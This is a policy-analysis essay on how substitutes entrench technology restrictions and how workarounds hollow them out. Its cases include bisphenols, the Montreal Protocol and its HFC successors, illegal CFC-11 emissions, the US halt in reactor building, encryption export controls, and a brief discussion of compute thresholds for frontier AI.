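# Substitutes and technical workarounds: how alternatives keep technology restrictions in place or undo them

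## What separates a substitute from a workaround?

A restriction on a technology is a law, treaty, funding rule or lasting halt that keeps people from developing or using it as far as they otherwise would. Examples include the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone-damaging refrigerants and propellants known as CFCs; the long halt in building US nuclear reactors; limits on US federal funding for embryonic stem cell research; Europe's rules on genetically modified crops; and US export controls on AI chips. Each is meant to prevent a particular harm or wrong, called its targeted harm.

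People who lose a technology usually look for another way to get what it gave them, and what they find helps determine whether the restriction lasts and whether it does any good. A *substitute* gives users much of what the restricted technology did, without the targeted harm. A *workaround* complies with the wording of the restriction, or falls outside its reach, but still does what the restricted technology did, usually with the same harm. Substitutes tend to *entrench* a restriction, making it easier to keep because the people it binds lose little. Workarounds tend to *hollow out* a restriction, leaving the rule in force while the targeted harm continues by another route.

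Some alternatives exist before the rule does. Others come from induced innovation, the research and invention that a rule or price makes worthwhile. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (Stewart, 2010), a review of the literature across industries, links the kind of invention to the breadth of the rule. If the rule is narrow, firms can invent something it does not cover, which Stewart calls circumventive innovation. A bank facing rules on checks, for example, may develop electronic transfers. If the rule is broad, as with emissions targets for vehicles, the new product still has to satisfy it, and that is compliance innovation. The distinction is useful, but it sorts inventions by their legal position, which does not settle whether the harm has gone. An electronic transfer might fall outside the rules on checks and also be free of whatever the regulator disliked about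 checks.

### Benefit, targeted harm, shifted harm

It is safer to ask three questions about any alternative: how much of the benefit it delivers, how much of the targeted harm it carries, and whether it brings a shifted harm, meaning a different harm that the restriction does not cover.

Manufacturers long used bisphenol A (BPA) in plastics, food packaging and thermal receipt paper. Toxicologists now regard it as a potent endocrine disruptor, a chemical that interferes with hormones. Canada banned polycarbonate baby bottles containing it, and in December 2024 the European Commission barred it from packaging and other materials that touch food. Many manufacturers switched to close chemical relatives such as bisphenol S (BPS). The Government of Canada's *Technical consultation* on BPA alternatives attributes this shift to regulation and shoppers' demand for "BPA-free" goods. BPS provides BPA's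 benefits well enough to have become one of the two most widely used replacements, but it does badly at avoiding the harm that the restrictions target. *Beyond Estrogenicity* (2025), a laboratory comparison of BPA with its alternatives, reports that the EU has classed BPS, like BPA, as a reproductive toxicant.

This is usually called regrettable substitution. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* (2023) applies the term to chemicals that replaced toxic ones without being assessed for toxicity and later proved toxic themselves. By the definitions above, BPS is a workaround, whether or not its buyers meant to evade a restriction.

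Germany's exit from nuclear power is a clearer example of a substitute that shifts harm. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government decided to close its reactors, and coal replaced part of the lost electricity. A coal plant cannot melt down and leaves no spent nuclear fuel, so it avoids the harms the closures targeted, but it pollutes the air. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half the reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 premature deaths a year. They estimated the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion a year.

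### What a ban costs and what it prevents

Suppose a technology is worth 100 a year to its users and does 60 a year of harm to other people. A government bans it, and the users move to the best alternative they can find. They lose 100 minus what the alternative is worth to them. The ban prevents 60 minus however much of the same kind of harm the alternative does.

| Best alternative (illustrative figures) | Cost of the ban to users | Harm prevented | Net effect |
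|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Worth 95, harmless | 5 | 60 | +55 |
| (b) Worth 95, does 57 of harm | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| (c) Worth 40, harmless | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| (d) None | 100 | 60 | −40 |

Users lose as much in (a) as in (b), so they have the same small reason to lobby for repeal or break the law, even though one ban removes all the harm and the other removes a twentieth of it. An ineffective ban can therefore last as long as an effective one, and how long a restriction lasts is poor evidence that it works.

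The bans in (a), (c) and (d) prevent the same amount of harm, but users have twelve times as much reason to fight the ban in (c) as the one in (a), and twenty times as much to fight the one in (d). On these figures, the ban in (d) isn't worth having anyway. If the harm were 600 instead of 60, it would be well worth having, but it would still be the hardest of the four to keep.

Shifted harm reduces a ban's net gain without changing anyone's incentive to obey. If the harmless alternative in (a) turns out to do 20 a year of some other damage to third parties, the net gain falls from 55 to 35, while the users still lose only 5. If the shifted harm exceeds 55, the ban does more damage than good, even though the users have no new reason to complain.

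The figures also change over time. When a ban leaves no alternative, inventors can gain up to 100 a year by finding one. They gain the same amount whether their invention is harmless or does everything the old technology did, including the harm, unless the rule distinguishes between the two.

### Costless to whom?

The table groups all "users" together, though they are almost never one party. Stewart notes in a footnote that firms almost never bear the burden of a regulation equally, because their costs vary with size and other factors. A company that already makes the alternative may profit from a ban that closes its competitor. Calling a restriction costless means very little without specifying which group it is costless for, such as the makers of the restricted product, their customers, the makers of the alternative, or people who never bought either.

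It matters most where many people each lose a little. Rick Korzekwa, summarizing three of Heninger's case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), observes that much of the gain from building more nuclear plants would be better public health. That gain would be spread over a whole population, and no utility could charge for it. So a country can forgo tens of billions of dollars a year while no single company loses enough to fight seriously for the technology. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty over who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

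### Three kinds of rule and their gaps

Inspectors can seldom observe a harm directly in time to stop it, so legislators attach the rule to something easier to establish. Workarounds arise when people can avoid that thing and still cause the harm.

A process-based rule depends on how a thing is made. Most rules on genetically modified crops work this way. In *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, Eckerstorfer, Engelhard and colleagues (2019) compared ten jurisdictions and classed eight as process-oriented, including the EU, though some experts dispute that classification. The other two, the United States and Canada, had product-oriented systems. A breeder can get around a process-based rule by producing a similar plant with a method that the drafters did not foresee or chose to exempt. Eckerstorfer and colleagues found that each type of system had features of the other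 in practice and that neither was better in general. What a system covered depended more on its detailed criteria and exceptions than on its type, and they did not conclude that all regulators should switch to judging products.

A product-based rule applies to what the finished product is, so the workaround is to alter the product until it is legally something else. Washington State restricts bisphenols as a class. Its Department of Ecology, quoted in EHN's *Regulating chemicals by class*, defines a bisphenol as any "chemical with two phenol rings connected by a single linker atom." This definition covers BPS and dozens of similar chemicals, but not BADGE, a compound with a similar structure. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *BPA Free Does Not Mean Bisphenol Free* (2024), BADGE has similar health effects and is still common in epoxy glues, paints and coatings.

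Makers of synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis, do this routinely. Chemists think of the molecule as four modules: a head, a linker, a core and a tail. If a maker swaps one module, a law that lists banned compounds by name no longer applies. The British mortality figures in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026) show the turnover. The count for 5F-ADB reached 50 in 2018, the year China brought it under control, and dropped to 5 in 2019, while the combined count for two compounds that China had not yet controlled, 5F-MDMB-PICA and MDMB-4en-PINACA, rose from 1 to 33.

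Broader definitions appear to make the next workaround harder to find, but not impossible. Germany began in 2016 to ban combinations of structural features instead of named compounds, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* (2022) describes how drugs with unfamiliar tails followed. China banned seven families of cores in July 2021, and manufacturers then appear to have moved to other cores, according to *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* (2023). In the British figures, however, the counts for the compounds that China controlled in 2021 fell from 100 that year to 10 the next, and the two identified newcomers outside the ban account for only 3. One year's fall could have other causes, and Britain has a generic law of its own.

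A specification-based rule depends on a measured quantity, such as the speed of a chip. (Stewart uses "specification standards" differently, for rules that prescribe a particular design or technology.) Such rules are attractive because numbers are easy to check and hard to dispute. But engineers also know the limit, so they can design a product to fall just below it, as chip designers did under American export controls, or look for performance in qualities the rule doesn't measure.

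### What historical restraint has taught people about AI

Proposals to restrict AI mostly concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train such a model by adjusting its internal parameters over an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations, measured in FLOP, is the model's training compute, and a rule that applies above a certain amount of it sets a compute threshold. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. A rule could limit training without limiting inference, so existing models could stay in use. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Heninger argues that training is a practical place to regulate because leading models need a great deal of compute, which is expensive and easy to track. He concedes that more efficient algorithms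 might change this, though he expects progress on them to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field.

Several writers have looked at technologies that societies held back in the past to ask whether they could also hold back AI. These writers pay surprisingly little attention to alternatives.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers examples such as radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet precursor of the internet, and argues that restraint is more common than most people think. Maas is cautious about extending this to AI, because restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses on the way to the final goal, and AI has many. He lists cost, treaty commitments, infighting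 and public pressure among the reasons for restraint, but mentions alternatives only in a phrase about technologies that looked "redundant with other technologies." That seems too little even for his own examples, since buyers who turned away from electric cars could buy petrol cars instead. Electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it, which Maas attributes to the petrol car's masculine image and its appeal to people who wanted to go touring.

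Heninger's calculations rely heavily on alternatives, but his lessons leave them out. In his nuclear study, he values reactors by comparing them with whatever else would generate the electricity. If lighter regulation made nuclear power cheaper and a fifth of American generation moved to it from coal, the direct saving would be $16 billion a year. If the same share moved from natural gas instead, the saving would be "marginal." Yet the study's takeaways concern political decisions, reactions to accidents, small groups of advocates and accumulating regulation, and don't mention the alternatives.

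Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The report compares them on four characteristics: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and involves physical assets that a government can control. Vermeer did not include whether users could get the same thing elsewhere, although the report's account of encryption suggests that it should be included.

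For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because the National Security Agency feared losing its ability to read foreign communications. The controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of encryption, but motivated users, probably the people the agency worried about most, got it anyway. For them the ban resembled case (b), easy to live with and nearly without effect. But there is some evidence that American software companies lost market share to foreign firms free of such rules. The controls also shifted harm elsewhere, because engineers wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to the practice. As banking, health care and online commerce came to depend on encryption, American business turned against the policy. Legislation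 and court rulings on free speech weakened enforcement, and the government largely dismantled the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996.

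## Did CFC substitutes come before the Montreal Protocol or because of it?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They began as a successful substitute themselves, coming into commercial use in 1928 as refrigerator coolants in place of gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they were cheap. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and fire extinguishers, and to clean microchips.

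The stability that makes CFCs safe indoors also makes them dangerous to the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine reacts with ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), and the product reacts with a single oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which releases the chlorine to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974.

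The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the cut into a full phase-out, with exemptions for some uses that lacked a substitute, and extended the rules to more chemicals. Developing countries had until 2010. Within a decade of the signing, world production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

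Some writers on the Montreal Protocol hold that industry had CFC substitutes ready before the negotiators met. Others, including the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, hold that the treaty pushed industry into developing them. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, by the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025), was the first quantitative attempt to settle the question.

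### The case that substitutes came first

The usual account centers on DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs in the late 1970s. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Around the time when the Protocol was signed, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market." On this account, DuPont backed regulation because a ban would create demand for substitutes it could sell.

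The United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978, as did Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries. The bans cost almost nothing, because shops already sold pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing the other uses of CFCs. Many of those uses had no such cheap replacement, and industry blocked the proposal.

Scott Barrett, another economist, generalized this account in 1994. No world government can make a country keep an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better inside it than outside. In his model, each country bears the whole cost of its own pollution cuts, while all countries share the benefit. As an invented example, suppose 100 countries could each make a cut that costs 10 and is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If they all cut, each pays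 10 and gains 100. But a country that stays out while the others cut saves 10 and loses only 1, so every country is tempted to stay out. If the cut cost 0.5 instead, each country would make it without a treaty.

Barrett showed that large coalitions form only when cuts are cheap, which is also when countries would make most of them anyway. Dugoua explains that economists came to treat Montreal as the leading example of this result. They had some evidence, since the EPA found in 1987 that the benefits of controlling CFCs, mostly from cancers avoided, far exceeded the costs to industry. But benefits that large could exceed the costs even if the cuts were expensive, so the finding does not show that substitutes were ready.

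### Dugoua's test

If industry had working substitutes before 1987, it should have done much of the research by then. Dugoua measured that research by counting patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 molecules. Twelve come from a December 1988 report on how the likely replacements would behave in the atmosphere, and histories of the treaty mention the other two. A chemical can have many names (HCFC-22, one of the 14, has 39 others), so she collected all the names from a chemical database and searched for them in about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, and dated the patents by application date.

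The counts were low and nearly flat until 1987, then climbed steeply. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, DuPont's early candidate for a CFC substitute, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

Chemical research might have been growing in general, so Dugoua needed a comparison group of similar molecules that the treaty did not affect. She chose them from the hazardous air pollutants listed in American law, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She excluded three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes, along with any that appeared in more than ten times as many documents as the average substitute. She then kept the 28 whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the substitutes. She used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group's document counts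 after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' counts. She also adjusted for the documents' topics, using an algorithm that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together.

By this method, the treaty added about 21 patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, compared with an average of 5.4 a year before the treaty. It also added about 13 articles a year through 1995, compared with 2.2 a year before the treaty.

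Nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute, so this method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as one and counted each document once. She compared this group with a "synthetic control," a weighted combination of air pollutants that matched the substitutes' record up to 1985. The estimated effects were smaller, at 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year for the whole group. To check this result, she repeated the calculation for each comparison chemical as though the treaty had applied to it, and few showed a rise as large.

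| Estimated increase after 1987 | 2021 working paper | Manuscript of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, difference-in-differences | 400% | almost 400% |
| Articles, difference-in-differences | 500% | 576% |
| Patents, synthetic control | about 135% | about 135% |
| Articles, synthetic control | about 180% | 177% |

The study appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, with no percentages in its abstract. The abstract of Dugoua's 2021 working paper gave the 400% and 500% figures. Her 2023 manuscript, finished three days before the journal accepted the study, has the higher figure for articles in its results but still gives 500% in its introduction. The synthetic-control figures are safer to quote than these percentages because they avoid the double counting, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

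It's less certain that the treaty alone deserves the credit. The estimates include the effects of everything that happened to CFCs in those years, including the London and Copenhagen amendments and the national laws that put them into effect. Scientists also established in March 1988, six months after the signing, that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Rockström, González and Zaelke, 2025) lists consumer boycotts among the causes of the ozone layer's rescue, and news about the hole might have encouraged them. Dugoua tested the role of consumer pressure by looking at six substitutes used only in products that shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers, and found that patents rose sharply for almost all of them too. That is good evidence against consumer pressure as the main cause. But the discovery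 could also have led companies to expect stricter laws even without the treaty, and her comparison can't separate that effect from the treaty's. Her list of molecules also dates from after the treaty, so it may favor those that companies had by then decided to pursue.

In Dugoua's monthly counts, patent applications for CFC substitutes climbed gradually after September 1987. If companies had done the research earlier and kept it secret until a ban made it worth patenting, applications should have spiked within months as rivals raced to file first. DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply within weeks for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies, but they applied for most of their patents after 1989. Of the 566 firms that took out patents on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

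### A known molecule and a finished product

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "substitute" can mean either a chemical formula or something that a factory can buy and use. The formulas were old. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms per molecule. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon. Chemists knew that a good replacement would probably be a compound of this kind, since it had to behave much like a CFC, and the earliest patents on such compounds date to the 1930s.

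Before a refrigerator maker could use a known compound, someone had to find a cheap way to make it in bulk, test whether it was toxic, learn what it did in the atmosphere and redesign equipment around it. The compressor oil might also have to change, and lubricants became an important category among the substitute patents only after 1987. Dugoua calls these known compounds "new-to-the-industry" as opposed to "new-to-the-world."

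A few substitutes were further along. Manufacturers already produced HCFC-22 on a large scale, and in 1988 American regulators approved it for making fast-food packaging. But a full phase-out required new products for most refrigeration and air conditioning.

With its 1980 patent, DuPont had a candidate substitute and a process for making it seven years before the treaty, but little reason to commercialize them. Dugoua, relying on Edward Parson's history of the ozone negotiations, reports that manufacturers ended their research programs around 1981. They estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, a difference customers had no reason to pay without a ban, and the new American administration strongly opposed regulation.

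The early candidates still mattered, because they gave companies reason to think they could meet a 50% cut if they spent enough on research. DuPont also risked little if this proved wrong, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue in 1986. Dialogue Earth quotes Karen Litfin comparing the situation to the chicken and the egg: there could be no substitutes without regulation, and many people thought there could be no regulation without at least the promise of substitutes. The evidence supports the word "promise", since the prospect of substitutes helped to produce the treaty, but most of the work of making them usable came afterwards.

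### How the treaty drew substitutes out

The negotiators of 1987 tried for a complete ban and failed, partly because industry lobbied against it. The weaker target, a 50% cut with a deadline eleven years away, may have worked better than it looked. Companies could make the first reductions cheaply, by recycling CFCs, wasting less of them or switching to chemicals already on the market. Later reductions would cost much more, and nobody knew how much. The target was easy enough to accept, but it gave every producer reason to expect the market for CFCs to shrink.

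The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and threatened to ban trade in goods made with CFCs. Barrett argued in a later paper (1999) that these measures solved the enforcement problem. In the invented example above, a country that stays out is better off by 9, so a trade penalty of more than 9 would make it join if enough of its trading partners had already joined to impose one. The measures also gave producers that paid for research on substitutes less reason to fear that foreign rivals would undercut them with cheap CFCs.

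Dugoua adds induced innovation to Barrett's model by letting the cost of further cuts fall as countries make the early ones. Suppose the trade penalty is only 3. A country would still refuse a cut that costs 10, because refusing saves it 10 and loses it 4 (the penalty plus its share of the benefit). If work on the earlier, cheaper cuts brings the cost down to 3, the country gains by making the cut. On her reading, this is what happened between 1987 and 1992, when governments that could not agree on a ban in Montreal agreed on one in two further steps. The theory is plausible and the dates fit it. But the rich countries all ratified the treaty between April and December 1988 and faced the same package of measures, so her data can't show which measure had the most effect.

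The Multilateral Fund, the part of the package that pays for developing countries to switch, probably did little to start the research. It dates from the London meeting of 1990, and patenting had already risen significantly by 1989. Almost all the patents belonged to American, European and Japanese applicants, who weren't the fund's beneficiaries. But the fund helped substitutes spread. Without it, poorer countries would have had to pay for new equipment to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused, and many might have stayed outside the treaty and kept using CFCs.

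### From ozone to climate

HCFCs still contain chlorine, so they also deplete ozone, though less than CFCs. They served as a temporary replacement, and governments later scheduled them for elimination too. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, developed countries completed that phase-out in 2020, apart from very small amounts for servicing old equipment, and developing countries have until 2030.

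HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. This is an unusual case of shifted harm, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too, so the switch did not introduce a new kind of damage. The problem was that the market for replacements kept growing, and the treaty did not limit HFCs until 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. It attributes this mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs, along with the spread of cooling appliances.

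In October 2016, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend it to cover HFCs, the first chemicals on its list that do not deplete ozone. Developed countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut theirs by 80% by 2045, and ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia must cut theirs by 85% by 2047. The Secretariat projects that HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment, and that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) gives a range of 0.3–0.5°C.

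Ten years on, the amendment is doing fairly well. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets, though for most developing countries that target was only a freeze. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that had not ratified included Iran, Iraq and Qatar. Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an earlier draft of the briefing, notes that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places. That might partly explain why some countries have not ratified, but it can't be the only reason, because Monaco and Ukraine have not ratified either.

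Funding is a weaker point. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new. During the negotiations, allAfrica reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the $695 million covers 41% to 57% of it.

Manufacturers are now investing in hydrofluoroolefins (a related family of chemicals with much less effect on the climate), hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide. Hydrocarbons burn and ammonia is poisonous, the same hazards that CFCs removed from refrigerators in 1928. Engineers can manage these hazards better now, and part of the fund's money pays for safety standards and technician training.

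### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. By 2010 the worldwide ban on producing it was in force, and foam makers had replacements such as HCFC-141b, which is similar enough to CFC-11 to require little change in equipment. If a good substitute removes the motive to violate the ban, CFC-11 emissions should have kept falling as old foam and refrigerators wore out.

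In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced that CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2016 had been 25% above the 2002–2012 average, an increase of more than 13,000 tonnes a year. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* describes how scientists then traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Journalists and campaigners found foam makers there using CFC-11. Chinese officials confirmed that inspectors had found banned chemicals in factories, though in very small amounts compared with what the atmospheric measurements implied. The officials also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants, according to the science news service idw.

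Emissions then dropped quickly, from an annual average of 69,000 tonnes in 2014–2018 to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level of 2008–2012, according to Science News. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) concluded that the ozone layer's recovery had avoided any substantial delay, "perhaps" thanks to timely reporting and Chinese action. The "perhaps" is justified because they date the fall in production to 2017–2018, and some of it may have come before the announcement. They also estimate that eastern China now holds up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013, probably in new foam, which will leak for years.

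The episode suggests that a substitute affects governments and individual producers differently. China's government did not defend CFC-11 or ask to leave the treaty, and it had little reason to, since its industry could make foam legally. But a small foam maker can profit from cheating if the banned chemical is even slightly cheaper than the legal one and the chance of getting caught is low. The schedule for removing HCFCs may have made this worse by restricting a convenient legal replacement for CFC-11 in the same years. In the terms of the earlier table, an alternative worth 95 to its users instead of 100 gives nobody much reason to fight the ban, but anyone who secretly breaks it can still gain 5.

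This cheating was small compared with what the ban achieved. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Other leaks are legal, or at least harder to classify. The treaty lets factories make CFCs as feedstock, raw material used up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* links some unexpected CFC emissions to the manufacture of HFCs, which would mean that making the substitute releases some of what it replaced. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

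Only air samples revealed the CFC-11, because the producers did not report it. Scientists now also find more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis of the HFC-23 gap, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on measures against illegal trade.

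## Why did the halt in US reactor building meet so little resistance?

US utilities stopped ordering reactors at the end of the 1970s, although the country never banned nuclear power. They cancelled about half of the reactors they had already ordered and did not start building another until 2013. Safety rules, lawsuits and public fear made reactors slower and more expensive to build, so writers such as Heninger treat the halt as a case of restraint. Few companies or voters fought it. One explanation is that Americans had so much cheap coal and gas that doing without more reactors cost them nothing.

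That explanation fits the utilities fairly well from the 1980s onward. It doesn't explain why orders collapsed, and it leaves out the people who breathed the smoke from coal plants.

### Half the orders came to nothing

The economist Lucas Davis tabulated American reactor orders by decade. The figures below come from Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*.

| Decade of order | Reactors ordered | Share finished | Average years from order to operation |
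|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 6 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 1960s | 88 | 89% | 8.6 |
| 1970s | 155 | 25% | 14.1 |

Utilities never finished about 126 of the 249 reactors they ordered. In 1974, at the height of the boom, the United States had 54 working reactors and another 197 on order. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected reactors to supply half of American electricity by the end of the century. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), the commission expected electricity use to keep rising rapidly and projected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have covered average consumption that year.

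The forecasts failed because growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil crisis. Nivola (2004), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States*, puts the growth in consumption at nearly 7% a year before 1974 and about 3% afterwards. Over ten years, demand would rise by 97% at the earlier rate but only 34% at the later one, so a utility that planned for 7% would not see about two-thirds of the growth it expected. Reactors suffered most from such mistakes because they took so long to build and their owners had to spend at least two-thirds of the total cost before selling any electricity.

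Inflation made the problem worse. For years utilities had kept their prices steady, and state regulators had left them alone. In the early 1970s most large utilities had to ask for price increases, some for the first time in 25 years, and regulators responded by examining their spending on reactors more closely. By the end of September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine.

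The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 injured nobody, but it frightened the public and led regulators to tighten their standards, and new orders ceased. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five main reasons why power plants were cancelled or delayed: slower growth in demand, trouble raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and shortages of materials and skilled workers.

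By then some of the abandoned plants were far along. The Washington Public Power Supply System deferred a reactor that was 60% complete after investing $2.1 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, put that plant on the cover of a 1984 report and described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider." The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, stopped work on two reactors at Bellefonte in Alabama in 1988, after spending $2.5 billion and largely completing one of them. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished and connected to the grid but never sold electricity. Its owner and New York's governor agreed in 1989 to close it because they could not settle how to evacuate nearby residents in an emergency.

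### Coal first, then gas

Coal was the main alternative to nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal price controls had caused shortages of natural gas, and few utilities had combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. In 1978 Congress also passed the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, which restricted the building of new oil and gas power plants for nine years. The act encouraged nuclear power as well as coal, but utilities did not go back to ordering reactors.

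The collapse that began in 1974 followed a change in the demand forecast. Cheap coal can't have caused it, because the real price of coal was then the highest ever, according to Davis. Coal prices later fell steadily in the two decades or so before Nivola wrote, which helps explain why utilities did not return to reactors once they needed new plants. By 2002 coal supplied half of the country's electricity.

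Congress repealed the restrictions on gas in 1987. Power plants burned 2.6 trillion cubic feet in 1988 and 5.7 trillion in 2002. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports in *Nuclear Power in the USA* that companies built about 270,000 megawatts of gas-fired plant between 1992 and 2005, against 14,000 megawatts of coal and nuclear combined. A gas plant took about two years to build, and its owner paid only about a quarter of its lifetime cost up front. If the demand forecast was wrong, the owner could burn less gas.

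### Why nobody fought for reactors

Nivola argued that American politics had not been unusually hostile to nuclear power. Congress had subsidized research, limited the industry's liability for accidents and taken on the disposal of its waste, and only Japan had spent more on nuclear research and development. In 1992 Congress merged the separate permits for building and running a reactor into one. Still nobody ordered a reactor, which suggested to Nivola that the main barrier was financial.

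He gave four reasons why enthusiasm stayed low. Demand never returned to its old rate of growth, gas plants were quick and cheap to build, utilities had little reason to retire working coal plants, and more than a hundred old reactors were still running. The country had nearly 30% more generating capacity than it needed at peak demand. With that much spare capacity, utilities had little reason to spend years in court defending a new reactor, and neither did their customers, who still had enough electricity.

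France is a useful comparison because its utilities had no such reserves of coal and gas. It built 58 reactors in its main program, which came to supply 75% of its electricity. The French kept building even though, according to an estimate Davis cites, construction costs rose from $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1970s to $2,300 in the 1990s. But one country is weak evidence, and the French state utility also had public support, a close relationship with the safety regulator and almost a single reactor design. Nivola himself reports that nuclear development stalled in Italy and Sweden, neither of which had much coal or gas of its own.

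A comparison across many countries better supports the idea that a good alternative weakens resistance to a halt. In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) found that nuclear growth in democracies slowed more after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster where fossil fuel reserves were large. But Qian reads this as evidence of political capture by fossil fuel companies. Either explanation could fit, because large reserves provide cheap fuel and also enrich companies that have a reason to oppose reactors.

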